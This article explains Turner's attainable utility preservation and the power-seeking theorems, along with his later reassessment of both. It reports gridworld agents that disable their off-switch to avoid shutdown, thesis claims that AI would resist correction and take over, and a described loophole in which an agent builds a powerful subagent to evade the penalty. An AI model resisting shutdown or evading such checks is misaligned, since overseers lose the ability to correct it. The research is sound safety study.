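# How the authors of attainable utility preservation and the power-seeking theorems reassessed their own work, and whether citations changed

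## The two results, their authors, and the ways a result can be taken back

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), by Turner, Smith and colleagues, is a mathematical paper about artificial agents that always choose the best available action. NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, accepted it as a spotlight, a distinction given to a minority of its papers. In October 2024 the lead author, Alex Turner, wrote that he sometimes fantasizes about retracting it. He worried that readers took it as a guide to how trained AI systems will behave, though he had found no false theorem in it.

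Two years earlier, Turner had been blunter about his other well-known result, attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method for keeping an AI agent's side effects small. He called it "pointless for AGI alignment" and, in the same sentence, said how cool he found the experiments. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do, and alignment is the problem of making such systems act as people intend.

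### A robot, a patch of floor and a vase

Both results use terms from reinforcement learning (RL), a way of training a system by scoring its actions and making higher-scoring ones more likely.

A robot has to clean a patch of floor on the far side of a room. The direct path takes two moves but breaks a vase standing in the way, while a detour takes four moves and leaves the vase whole. To describe this as a Markov decision process (MDP), we list the states (where the robot is, whether the vase is whole, whether the patch is clean), the actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

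A reward function assigns a number to each state or action. Suppose the designers give 1 point when the patch gets clean and nothing for anything else, and each move multiplies the eventual reward by 0.9, so later points are worth less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "take the direct path". It is optimal if no other policy earns more total reward. The direct path earns 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the detour earns 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. The optimal policy therefore breaks the vase, because the reward function has no penalty for breakage. If the designers subtract half a point for breakage on the first move, the direct path earns only 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36, and the detour becomes optimal.

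An optimal policy is defined by the MDP and the reward function, without reference to training. A trained policy results from a particular history of trials and updates, in which the reward function's numbers control how the system is updated. A robot that never tried the direct path during training might keep taking the detour indefinitely, even though the direct path would score better. Much of the later dispute about the power-seeking paper is about how much one can infer about trained policies from a theorem about optimal ones.

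### What the impact work was for

The designers in the example could repair their reward function because they knew about the vase, but a real building contains too many breakable things for anyone to list. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, treated writing a reward function as a repeated game in which the designers supply a reward function, the agent optimizes it, and the designers see what went wrong and supply a better one. Some mistakes can't be undone this way. If a factory robot wrecks expensive equipment under the first reward function, the second won't restore it, however well the designers have written it.

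An impact measure is a formula for how much an action changes the world or someone's options. Designers subtract it from the agent's reward, which penalizes large side effects even where nobody thought to forbid them. They hoped to get useful work from a system with an incomplete or mistaken goal, without first writing down everything people value.

The most closely related work is *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), led by Victoria Krakovna. Its method penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. Breaking the vase, for example, makes every state with an intact vase unreachable. AUP instead penalizes the agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. The designers don't need to know which goal is the right one, provided that an agent that preserves its ability to achieve many arbitrary goals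 also preserves its ability to achieve the right one.

Turner made large claims for AUP when he introduced it in a 2018 blog post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*. He called it "a closed-form solution to low impact" and wrote that it seemed to take major steps towards neutralizing an advanced agent's drives to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources. He argued that with a safe impact measure, even an arbitrarily intelligent system with the wrong goals would do small bad things instead of big ones.

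By 2021 he had cooled. Interviewed by Daniel Filan for AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Turner separated a practical hope (a robot that does its job without breaking the furniture) from the ambitious one about AGI, and said that the ambitious one no longer excited him much. He asked Filan to imagine a very capable system with a knob for how much impact its operators allow. Competing firms would each have a reason to turn the knob a little further, and one of them turning it too far could be enough for a disaster. That is an objection to relying on impact measures even if they work perfectly, and no gridworld experiment could have answered it. (A gridworld is a toy environment of squares on which an agent moves about, and the first AUP experiments took place in several of them.)

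### What the power-seeking work was for

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. A robot that is switched off cannot clean the floor, water the plants or carry boxes, so staying on helps with nearly any task. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) retold a more drastic example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. A machine whose only objective is to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the whole planet into computing equipment. It does this without malice, because more computation raises its chance of success.

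When Turner began working on instrumental convergence in 2019, the case for it rested mostly on examples of this sort, and he knew of only one earlier attempt to formalize it, in a toy setting. Some researchers expected intelligent RL agents to seek resources and power. Others replied that such agents need not have human-like instincts for seeking them. Turner and colleagues offered their theorems as a way to clarify that disagreement. If one could prove under what conditions most reward functions favour keeping options open, the two camps could argue about whether those conditions hold instead of relying on intuitions about examples.

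This second line of work grew out of the first. Turner told Filan on AXRP that when he wrote the 2019 paper on AUP, he could not formally explain why preserving the ability to achieve random goals should preserve the ability to achieve the right one. He had only the everyday observation that an agent's abilities tend to increase or decrease together (for example, a dead agent can do nothing, and a faster one can do most things better). He wrote the power-seeking paper partly to find out what in the structure of an environment causes this.

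Turner also drew strong conclusions from the theorems at the time. In his thesis he wrote that they suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", since most goals an agent could have conflict with human ones. He predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, and he put the probability that unaligned AI wipes out humanity within fifty years at about 70 percent. He did not derive that figure from the mathematics, and he said the thesis would not lay out the full case for it. But he wrote that his formal theory "motivates the high stakes of the AI alignment problem", and the later reassessment is largely about that inference.

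### Dates and names

Turner did all of this work as a doctoral student at Oregon State University. His adviser there, Prasad Tadepalli, co-authored all four of the main papers.

After the 2018 blog post, Turner, Tadepalli and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, posted the first version of *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* on 26 February 2019 and the last revision on 10 June 2020. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, also appeared in June 2020, with Turner and Ratzlaff sharing first authorship. It extended AUP from small gridworlds to large, randomly generated environments modelled on Conway's Game of Life, and was also a NeurIPS spotlight.

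The power-seeking work overlaps with these dates. In July 2019 Turner began *Reframing Impact*, a series of posts he published as TurnTrout on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much alignment research first appears. The series includes an early account of power-seeking in MDPs, written with Logan Smith (Logan Riggs on the forum). A preprint of the technical paper followed later that year. By the time the paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2021, its authors were Turner, Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Tadepalli.

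The thesis, dated May 2022, collects both lines of work. Its first three chapters deal with side effects and the next two with power-seeking. The second power-seeking chapter is the sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli. It extends the results from optimal policies to a much wider class of decision procedures, and NeurIPS accepted it the same year.

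The reassessments began almost at once. In mid-2022, after finishing his doctorate, Turner published a retrospective on it that contains the verdict on AUP, and he added that he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking far earlier. In a footnote to the sequel, Turner and Tadepalli admit to using "reward function" somewhat loosely, since capable RL algorithms do not necessarily train systems that are best understood as optimizing reward. In March 2024, Turner published a wider attack, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024; "x-risk" is short for existential risk), partly because he worried that people were taking unsound arguments to policymakers in Washington. The remark about retraction dates from October 2024.

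Turner wrote these later judgments, apart from the footnote, in his own name. Hadfield-Menell, Ratzlaff, Smith, Shah and Critch did not sign them, so they are one author's opinion and not a shared regret, even though Turner is the lead author of all the work concerned.

### Four ways to take a result back

When people say a researcher has "disowned" a paper, they could mean at least four different acts, which have different consequences for anyone who wants to cite the work.

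An author can correct an error by replacing a false statement or a proof that has a gap. Readers of the 2018 post on AUP proposed small corrections of this kind to its definitions, such as removing a stray maximum from a formula. After a correction, citing authors should use the new statement, and there is seldom much left to dispute.

The venue or archive that published a paper can formally retract it, usually at the authors' request or after an investigation. It puts a notice on the paper itself, so anyone who finds the paper through a search also sees the warning. Turner's sentence about fantasizing was not a formal retraction and did not start the process for one. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" remains in the NeurIPS 2021 proceedings under all five names.

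Researchers also abandon lines of work, far more often than they retract papers and mostly without announcing it. Abandoning a method means judging that further work on it is not worthwhile, and that judgment can be right even if every published experiment holds up. Turner abandoned AUP in this sense. He said the method would not help with the problem he had built it for, but he did not say that the agents in his experiments had behaved differently from what he reported. Someone working on a more modest problem with a warehouse robot could agree with him and keep using AUP.

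Finally, an author can say that a correct result is misleading. The theorem follows from its assumptions, but its title, vocabulary or surrounding discussion leads readers to apply it where those assumptions fail. Turner makes this kind of complaint about the power-seeking paper. He objects that it treats reward as the agent's goal and so encourages people to predict how trained systems will behave from how optimal policies behave. He did not renounce the mathematics, and in the same reflections he wrote that the formalisms were elegant and that he felt happy and proud looking back on the theorems.

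The case of Turner's two results therefore mainly involves an abandoned method and a correct theorem that its lead author came to think misleading. Conferences and archives can publish corrections and process withdrawals, but they have no official way to record that a method was abandoned or that a lead author changed his mind about what a correct theorem is good for. A reader who finds the 2021 paper on its proceedings page could easily miss Turner's 2024 opinion of it.

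Later authors who cite AUP for what its experiments found don't need to change anything, but those who cite the power-seeking theorems have to take Turner's objection into account. They can keep the citation if they state the conditions under which the theorems hold (optimal policies, in an MDP, across permuted versions of a reward function) and argue separately for any claim about trained systems.

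## Experiments on attainable utility preservation and the authors' later verdict

AUP changes only the reward function in an agent's training. Turner and colleagues use the action value Q(s, a), a standard quantity in reinforcement learning, to measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward an agent can get by taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. Each auxiliary goal has its own reward function and so its own action value (Q₁, Q₂ and so on). ∅ stands for doing nothing.

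AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) ÷ Scale(s)

Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + |Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, ∅)| + …

Scale(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + Q₂(s, ∅) + …

R is the task reward, which may contain mistakes. The penalty adds up how much the action raises or lowers the agent's prospects for each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing. Dividing by the scale turns that sum into a proportion, so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. λ (lambda) sets the penalty's weight, and Turner and colleagues suggest reading it, loosely, as the designers' belief about how wrong R might be.

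The cleaning robot earns 0.81 by driving through the vase and about 0.66 by going round it. Suppose it also has three auxiliary goals. If it stands still in front of the vase, it could later earn 10, 6 and 4 points on them, or 20 in total. If it breaks the vase, it could earn only 4, 6 and 2. The penalty is 6 + 0 + 2 = 8, and dividing by the scale of 20 gives 0.4. With λ at 0.67, the default in the gridworld experiments, the robot loses 0.67 × 0.4, or about 0.27 points, on its first move. Discounting that loss by 0.9 lowers the direct path's return from 0.81 to about 0.57. If the detour hardly changes the three values, it still earns about 0.66 and is now the better route. With λ below about 0.43, the robot would still break the vase.

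In the gridworld experiments, each auxiliary reward function gives every state of the world a random number between 0 and 1, so the auxiliary goals don't have to be about vases. Some of the high-scoring states contain an intact vase, and a robot that has broken the vase can't reach them.

The formula penalizes gains in auxiliary values as well as losses, which matters when the designers are about to switch the robot off. A robot that is off earns nothing on any goal, so disabling the off-switch raises nearly all of its auxiliary values compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not penalize this.

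Even so, the simple formula barely penalizes the agent for avoiding a shutdown that is more than one step away. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch, and its only auxiliary goal pays 1 point for every step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.996) = 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249 by their calculation, because Q is calculated as if the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal from then on and so disable the switch at the second step. Before scaling, the penalty is therefore only 1, whereas comparing with an agent that is actually off would give 250. They address this by simulating several steps of inaction after each option and comparing the values at the end, when one simulated agent is on and the other is off. This requires a model that can predict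 how the environment will change.

### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, some borrowed from earlier work, each with one side effect to avoid. In Options, the shortest way to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays stuck. In Damage, a person paces across the path and the agent can bump into them. In Correction, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch, so the agent should accept shutdown and leave the task unfinished. In Offset, the agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt that would carry it to destruction, and it should not put the vase back. In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a person and the agent should not block it. An agent earned 1 point for completing the task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, but it could not see this deduction.

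They compared AUP with an ordinary RL agent, with Krakovna's relative reachability and with three altered versions of AUP. AUP itself compares acting with doing nothing afresh at every step, which is called the "stepwise" baseline. One altered version instead measured change from the starting state, another measured it from a world in which the agent had never acted, and a third penalized only decreases. All the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world, except for the ordinary agent and a "model-free" AUP that learned by trial and error. The AUP agents used 30 random auxiliary goals.

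| Method | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Ordinary RL agent | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
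| AUP, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

Only the full method passed all five tests, but the table is better evidence for its design choices than for attainable utility itself. Relative reachability failed Correction because avoiding shutdown makes no state harder to reach, and it failed Offset because its baseline assumes the agent never acted. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five too if it used a stepwise baseline and penalized absolute change. They also noted that Krakovna's group had got it to pass Offset by calculating reachability differently.

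The result more specific to AUP is that random goals worked and few were needed, with five being enough in Options. If an agent's abilities to pursue different goals were unrelated, one would expect to need an enormous number of random goals to find one resembling "don't trap the crate". Turner and colleagues took the result as support for the idea that these abilities rise and fall together.

Model-free AUP, which needs no model of the world, disabled the off-switch for any λ up to 1, for the reason in the 250-point example. A λ above 1 prevents this, but then the agent never finishes a task. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent's net reward is 1 − λ, which is negative.

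### SafeLife

SafeLife, which Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), has billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds. It adds a moving agent to Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building or removing patterns of certain colours, but the task reward doesn't depend on what happens to the fragile green patterns nearby. The agent can disturb a changing pattern by walking up to it. Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that AUP needed further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments, and the SafeLife study was an attempt at that.

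Goals that give each state a random number would have taken far too much experience to learn in a world this large, so Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary reward instead, learned without supervision. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw. The researchers then trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs images, to reduce each frame to one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to increase this reward, and the result supplied the Q in the penalty. It then spent 3.9 million steps learning the task with the penalty in force. The researchers raised λ slowly from 0.001 to 0.1 while the agent learned the task, because an agent that faces the full penalty too early learns to stand still.

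The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have been arranged without the agent. The table below gives AUP's results relative to an agent trained on the task reward alone with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard RL algorithm.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's task reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
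| Build patterns, easy version | 27.8% | higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about equal |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

AUP earned less reward than PPO in only one of the four tasks and more in two, although Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance on the main task. Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty accidentally worked as a "shaping" reward, an extra signal that helps an agent learn faster.

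The researchers also trained an agent with a cruder penalty, which deducted points for every cell that differed from its starting value. This agent disturbed fewer green cells than AUP in the pattern-removing task and the crowded building task, though it earned less reward. Three of the four tasks are static, so penalizing any change comes very close to measuring green-cell damage directly. AUP's advantage is clearest in the fourth task, where new cells keep appearing and the cruder agent wandered about and usually earned nothing.

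Turner later described the auxiliary goal in this study loosely, as a "single random objective". The autoencoder had learned from images of the environment, and this seems to matter. When the researchers instead used a truly random function of the image, it made no difference in the pattern-removing task, though it cut side effects by 48 percent in the task with random new cells.

Other results in the paper are reason for some caution about the best figures. In a separate set of runs on the easy building task, AUP's side effects with the same default settings were just over half of PPO's, rather than 27.8 percent. The appendix also suggests that AUP's performance depends on which randomly generated environments the agent gets, so the lower figure may be partly due to chance. In the main comparison, the agents were tested in the same environments they had trained in. When every episode used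 a new environment, all the AUP settings the researchers tried still had fewer side effects than PPO, though side effects generally rose. In SafeLife, four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one, whereas in the gridworlds more goals had meant fewer side effects. The researchers said this surprised them and left the cause an open question.

### What small tests can settle

Krakovna, who ran similar experiments on relative reachability, discussed the value of such experiments on AXRP in May 2021. She said that researchers have a clear idea of what a good agent should do in a tiny world, so they can check whether a proposed measure matches that idea. She added that writing the test also forces them to define terms such as "interference" precisely. The host, Daniel Filan, said he had once worked out on paper what relative reachability would do in an example and got it wrong, a mistake that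 running code would have caught.

Krakovna also gave an example of a misleading result from a toy world. She had built a gridworld to test whether an impact measure would lead an agent to push sushi off a conveyor belt before a person could eat it. One crude measure penalized the agent for being unable to return to the starting state. It passed because of a quirk in the gridworld, where the agent could never return to the starting state and so received the same penalty whatever it did.

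A failure in a gridworld is therefore more informative than a success. When the never-acted version of AUP puts the vase back on the belt, it shows a bad incentive that a more capable agent would presumably also have. A success shows only that the agent found nothing better to do with the moves available. The agents in these experiments had no materials to build machines with and nobody to deceive, and "do nothing" was already defined for them. In SafeLife, there may also have been a loophole that a modestly skilled agent never found. These limits don't count against AUP as a way to stop a simple robot from breaking things, but the experiments could give very little support to the 2018 claim, which was about arbitrarily intelligent systems.

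### Objections while the work was under way

Oliver Habryka, who recommended a grant for Turner, wrote at the time that work on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on what he saw as the core problems of alignment. He explained that he was endorsing how Turner did research, not the direction of it. He would have recommended a smaller grant or none if other people whose judgment he trusted had not been excited about the work.

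In response, Turner publicly asked for the reasons behind this pessimism and offered his own list, which he had drawn up in five minutes. He wrote that a solution to impact measurement probably wouldn't help anyone specify human values, and that developers under competitive pressure would cut corners on a safety measure that takes computing time. He also listed the worry he later raised with Filan, that a single developer could turn the impact knob too far. Turner quoted Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who expected things to go wrong gradually as people relied on AI to manage a world changing too fast for them to follow. Christiano asked what "low impact" would mean for a system whose job is to help people through such changes.

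Turner said he wanted to understand these objections rather than argue with them, so the exchange contains no rebuttal. The objections concern how useful a working impact measure would be, so most of them would still apply if the formula were improved.

Other critics looked at the formula itself. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) examined the choices that any such penalty requires. Designers must pick a baseline against which to measure change, and doing nothing is not always a safe one, because a self-driving car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. They must also choose how to measure change. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system running a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The system may choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases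 a larger amount of harmless oxygen, because the penalty depends on the size of the change and not on whether it is harmful.

The usual advice for choosing λ is to start high and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues point out that if the designer lowers it in fixed steps, the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing damage. This is more likely in a chaotic environment, where even ordinary actions such as moving about change a great deal. SafeLife is chaotic, and AUP worked there at some values of λ, but the agent stopped moving altogether when λ was high. Lindner and colleagues still considered impact measures promising for building safe AI systems.

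Turner discussed one of their examples, taken from Krakovna's later work, in his AXRP interview. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. AUP's stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the door is open, doing nothing means a broken vase, so AUP penalizes closing the door as an impact. A baseline in which the agent never acted would avoid this, but that baseline made agents put the rescued vase back on the belt. Turner said he didn't know of a cleaner way to get the benefits of the stepwise baseline without this problem, and that he wanted to understand better what makes an action count as doing nothing.

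The chemical plant raises a deeper difficulty. AUP appealed to Turner partly because it needed no information about human values. Krakovna had come to doubt that any impact measure could be useful without such information, a point she credited to Rohin Shah, later a co-author of the power-seeking paper. She proposed adding some information about human preferences to the measure. She was unsure whether this would be much easier than teaching an AI human values in general, but she thought it might produce a reward function that people could read and check more easily.

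Stuart Armstrong had designed impact measures that, by his own account, worked only in narrow circumstances. In an early 2020 LessWrong post, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, he argued that an agent could often build a second agent, which could then become very powerful, both without triggering the AUP penalty, because the penalty tracks only what the first agent could achieve. In a reply, a commenter who was evidently Turner called this the primary open challenge in impact measurement.

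Later that February, Turner gave a fuller answer. He proposed dropping the auxiliary goals and penalizing the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own task, reasoning that an agent seeks power in order to do its task better. This closed some loopholes. Armstrong objected that an agent able to restrict its own future actions could still distort the measurement, and Turner basically agreed. But Turner pointed out that critics had said before that some problem doomed AUP, and that those problems had turned out to be fixable, so he would be surprised if this one wasn't.

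That argument is reasonable for an ordinary engineering project but weaker here. People found each of those earlier flaws on paper, with no agent exploiting it, and they can't count on doing so when the measure is meant to restrain a superhuman system. The published experiments don't bear on the dispute, because agents in the gridworlds and SafeLife can't build other agents.

### The verdicts

By the time of the AXRP interview in September 2021, Turner had two reasons for doubt besides competition between firms. First, impact measures don't address inner alignment, the problem that a trained system may pursue something other than the objective its designers trained it on. A penalty in the reward function does little if the trained system doesn't act on that reward function. Second, he had come to think it was a mistake to have an AI pick the best outcome according to a written objective,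 because he believed nearly all such objectives would lead it to pick a catastrophic one. He supported this belief with the power-seeking paper, whose relevance to trained systems he later questioned. The inner-alignment reason does not depend on that paper and has held up better.

In the 2022 retrospective, *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner writes about his own habits and gives no technical argument against AUP to support the word "pointless". In 2019 Filan had advised him to develop an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem, but he kept putting it off because he didn't feel ready. He preferred problems with clear boundaries, where he could enjoy proving new theorems whether or not they were useful, and he says in this context that he should have stopped much earlier.

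Turner says he changed his mind after another researcher, Quintin Pope, brought him a different approach to alignment in the spring of 2022. He became more optimistic about the problem as a whole but more pessimistic about several older proposals, including AUP, though he noticed that his new understanding "didn't seem to present any specific objections" to them. He guessed that he had clung to the thought that they might work, and could admit his doubts only once he had something else to hope for.

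This account is candid and probably explains the timing of the verdict, but it is not evidence about the method. The arguments against using AUP for AGI are in the 2021 interview and the objections that preceded it. They justify giving up on AUP as a main line of defence, but Turner did not argue for the stronger claim that it is "pointless" for AGI.

In a reply to the retrospective, Krakovna agreed that impact measures are "not super useful for alignment (apart from deconfusion)", meaning apart from clarifying concepts, and said that she too had moved on from the topic. She had a higher opinion of the power-seeking research. Her agreement carries some weight because she had led the work on the main rival method and had no particular stake in AUP, but she gave it in a single sentence without reasons. Her interview the year before suggests one possible reason, doubt about measures that ignore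 human values, though she still described avoiding side effects as a way to prevent catastrophes.

In October 2024, Turner gave a different kind of reason. Between 2018 and 2021 he had expected AGI to take longer and to come through robots and agents trained by RL in simulated games. Language models arrived instead, and the old use cases now struck him as "quaint". He found it hard to imagine that a robot running on a language model would know its owner wanted a clean room, yet take the request so literally that it smashed vases to finish sooner. He allowed that such a robot might break a vase by accident because it mispredicted the effects of its actions. AUP would be little help with that, since the robot would also fail to predict the penalty.

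The argument covers misunderstood instructions, but not a system that understands what people want and does something else, which was always the more frightening case. It also doesn't show that AUP fails. Turner wrote only that the low-impact work "has not yet mattered for AGI". He imagined AUP helping to train language-model agents to check with their users before doing anything drastic, but added that perhaps one could just ask the agent to check. Others have since tried to adapt the idea to newer systems, as in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026).

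Neither Turner nor Krakovna disputes a measurement in any of these statements, and the objections from Habryka, Christiano and Armstrong don't concern the reported scores either. The closest thing to an overturned finding is the reversal between the two studies on the number of auxiliary goals, which Turner and his co-authors reported themselves in 2020.

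## What the power-seeking theorems prove

AUP worked with random auxiliary goals, so its success had to come from the environments, not the goals. In the power-seeking paper, Turner and colleagues therefore hold an MDP's states, actions and transition probabilities fixed and work out what optimal policies tend to do as the reward function varies.

### POWER as an average

The AUP penalty adds up changes in an agent's optimal values for a few auxiliary goals. POWER, in capitals to mark the formal quantity, averages optimal value over a whole probability distribution of reward functions:

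POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function drawn from the distribution, and R(s) is the reward it gives to state s. γ (gamma) is the discount factor, which was 0.9 for the cleaning robot. V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns starting from s. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over already being in s. They multiply by (1 − γ) ÷ γ because total reward grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and this factor converts the total into something like a reward per step.

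They calculate POWER for three states in a small example. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, much like the random goals in the AUP gridworlds. The agent can never leave the terminal state. From the second state, which we can call the visiting state, it can stay put or go to a neighbouring state, but must come straight back. From the free state, it can stay put or move to a neighbour and stay there.

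In the terminal state, the agent receives the same reward forever. That reward is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, which averages 1/2, so POWER is 1/2. From the free state, the agent picks the higher of two such rewards and keeps receiving it. The higher one averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3.

From the visiting state, the agent's best policy is to stay if its own state has the higher of the two rewards, and otherwise to alternate between the two states, collecting the neighbour's reward on odd steps and its own state's reward on even steps. Either way, the agent gets the higher of the two rewards on odd steps, which averages 2/3, and its own state's reward on even steps, which averages 1/2. Each even step counts γ times as much as the odd step before it, so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2) ÷ (1 + γ).

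| State | POWER | γ near 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Visiting | (2/3 + γ/2) ÷ (1 + γ) | 0.667 | 0.611 | 0.583 |
| Free | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The formula is easy to check at γ = 0.5, where the factor (1 − γ) ÷ γ equals 1. V* averages 1, 1.111 and 1.167 in the three states, and subtracting the average starting reward of 0.5 gives the figures in the table. A very impatient agent gives little weight to having to return from a visit, so the visiting state is nearly as good for it as the free one. The difference is larger for a patient agent.

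An action "seeks POWER" only relative to another action, when it leads to at least as much POWER on average. By this definition, an agent that declines to switch itself off is already seeking POWER. On AXRP, Turner gave Daniel Filan the example of phoning a friend before going shopping. Asking the friend for a lift keeps more options open than saying you hate them, so it seeks POWER relative to saying that. Turner also said that power-seeking isn't bad in itself, though he thought most of the ways an AI might use great power would probably be catastrophic.

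For a patient agent, POWER changes mainly when the agent takes a step it can't undo. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99.

POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any goal, however hard that is. Some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, so by this measure you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues give an example in an appendix, where an agent can reach five end states but needs one particular action out of an astronomically large number to reach either of two of them. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, its POWER is 5/6, which assumes it can find all five. The equivalent figure is 3/4 for an agent that knows how to reach only the other three, and 1/2 for one that acts at random.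 An option with more POWER can therefore offer a real agent less. Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER for agents with limited knowledge, but their main theorems use the original one.

### Counting permuted reward functions

The ranking in the table depends on the uniform distribution. If every reward function in the distribution rewarded only the terminal state, that state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its own rearrangements so that they can say staying alive "tends" to be better without choosing a distribution.

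Suppose a robot will end the day switched off, at its charging dock or by the window, and then stay in that state. Once off, it can't turn back on, but if it stays on, it can still choose between the dock and the window. A reward function gives the three final states 3, 2 and 1 points in some order, and nothing else affects the reward.

| Off | Dock | Window | Where the optimal policy ends |
|---|---|---|---|
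| 3 | 2 | 1 | off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | dock |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | dock |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | window |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | window |

These six reward functions form an orbit, the set of all reward functions made by permuting one function's rewards among the states. Staying on is optimal for four of them. Any three different reward values would give the same result.

The proof uses a single swap, so it works even in environments with too many permutations to list. If we exchange the rewards for "off" and "dock", the first row of the table becomes the third and the second becomes the fourth. The swap thus gives each reward function that makes switching off optimal its own partner that makes staying on optimal. Staying on is therefore optimal for at least as many reward functions as switching off. It is optimal for more because the swap also turns the last two rows into each other, and both make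 staying on optimal.

The general argument works in the same way. A larger branch of an environment contains a copy of a smaller one if swapping states in pairs turns every possible future in the smaller branch into a possible future in the larger one. A "future" is a record of how often the agent visits each state under some policy, with later visits discounted. If a reward function makes the smaller branch strictly better, applying the swap to that function produces one that makes the larger branch strictly better.

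Turner and colleagues then define "most" by counting within each orbit. For example, staying on beats switching off for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members make staying on strictly better as make switching off strictly better. Ties count for neither side. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the orbit has three members. Two are ties because the robot gets 1 point whether it switches off or stays on, and in the third, staying on is strictly better.

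This is weaker than "most" in ordinary English, since a bare majority or even an exact balance satisfies it. Where the larger branch has useful extra options, the paper also proves that the opposite statement is false, but it doesn't give a percentage. We can work one out for the robot. With a thousand possible final places and all rewards different, being switched off is best in one in a thousand permutations. For environments in general, Turner and colleagues left open whether a million suitable swaps guarantee a stronger tendency than one swap does. By the time of the AXRP interview, Turner had a further result with quantitative bounds, under which the "vast, vast majority" of permuted variants would have such incentives.

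Counting within orbits has the advantage that the result doesn't depend on how common each kind of reward function is, but it also makes one sentence in the paper easy to misread. Turner and colleagues write that their results apply to "individual reward functions" as well as to distributions. They mean that most permutations of any given reward function will favour the larger branch, but the theorems don't establish whether the function itself is in that majority.

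The results don't automatically combine either. For most distributions, the terminal state has less POWER than the visiting state, and for most distributions, the visiting state has less than the free state. But these needn't be the same distributions, so the full ranking may not hold for most distributions. This caveat appears in a footnote in the paper.

### The theorems and their conditions

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, A and B, at the same state. Its main condition is that the futures after A contain a copy of the futures after B. There are two conclusions, and each needs a further condition:

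- If the agent can't return to the starting state after B, then for most reward distributions A leads to at least as much POWER as B.
- If the agent can reach the states beyond the fork only by taking A or B there (or an action with the same effect), then for most reward distributions A is at least as likely as B to be optimal.

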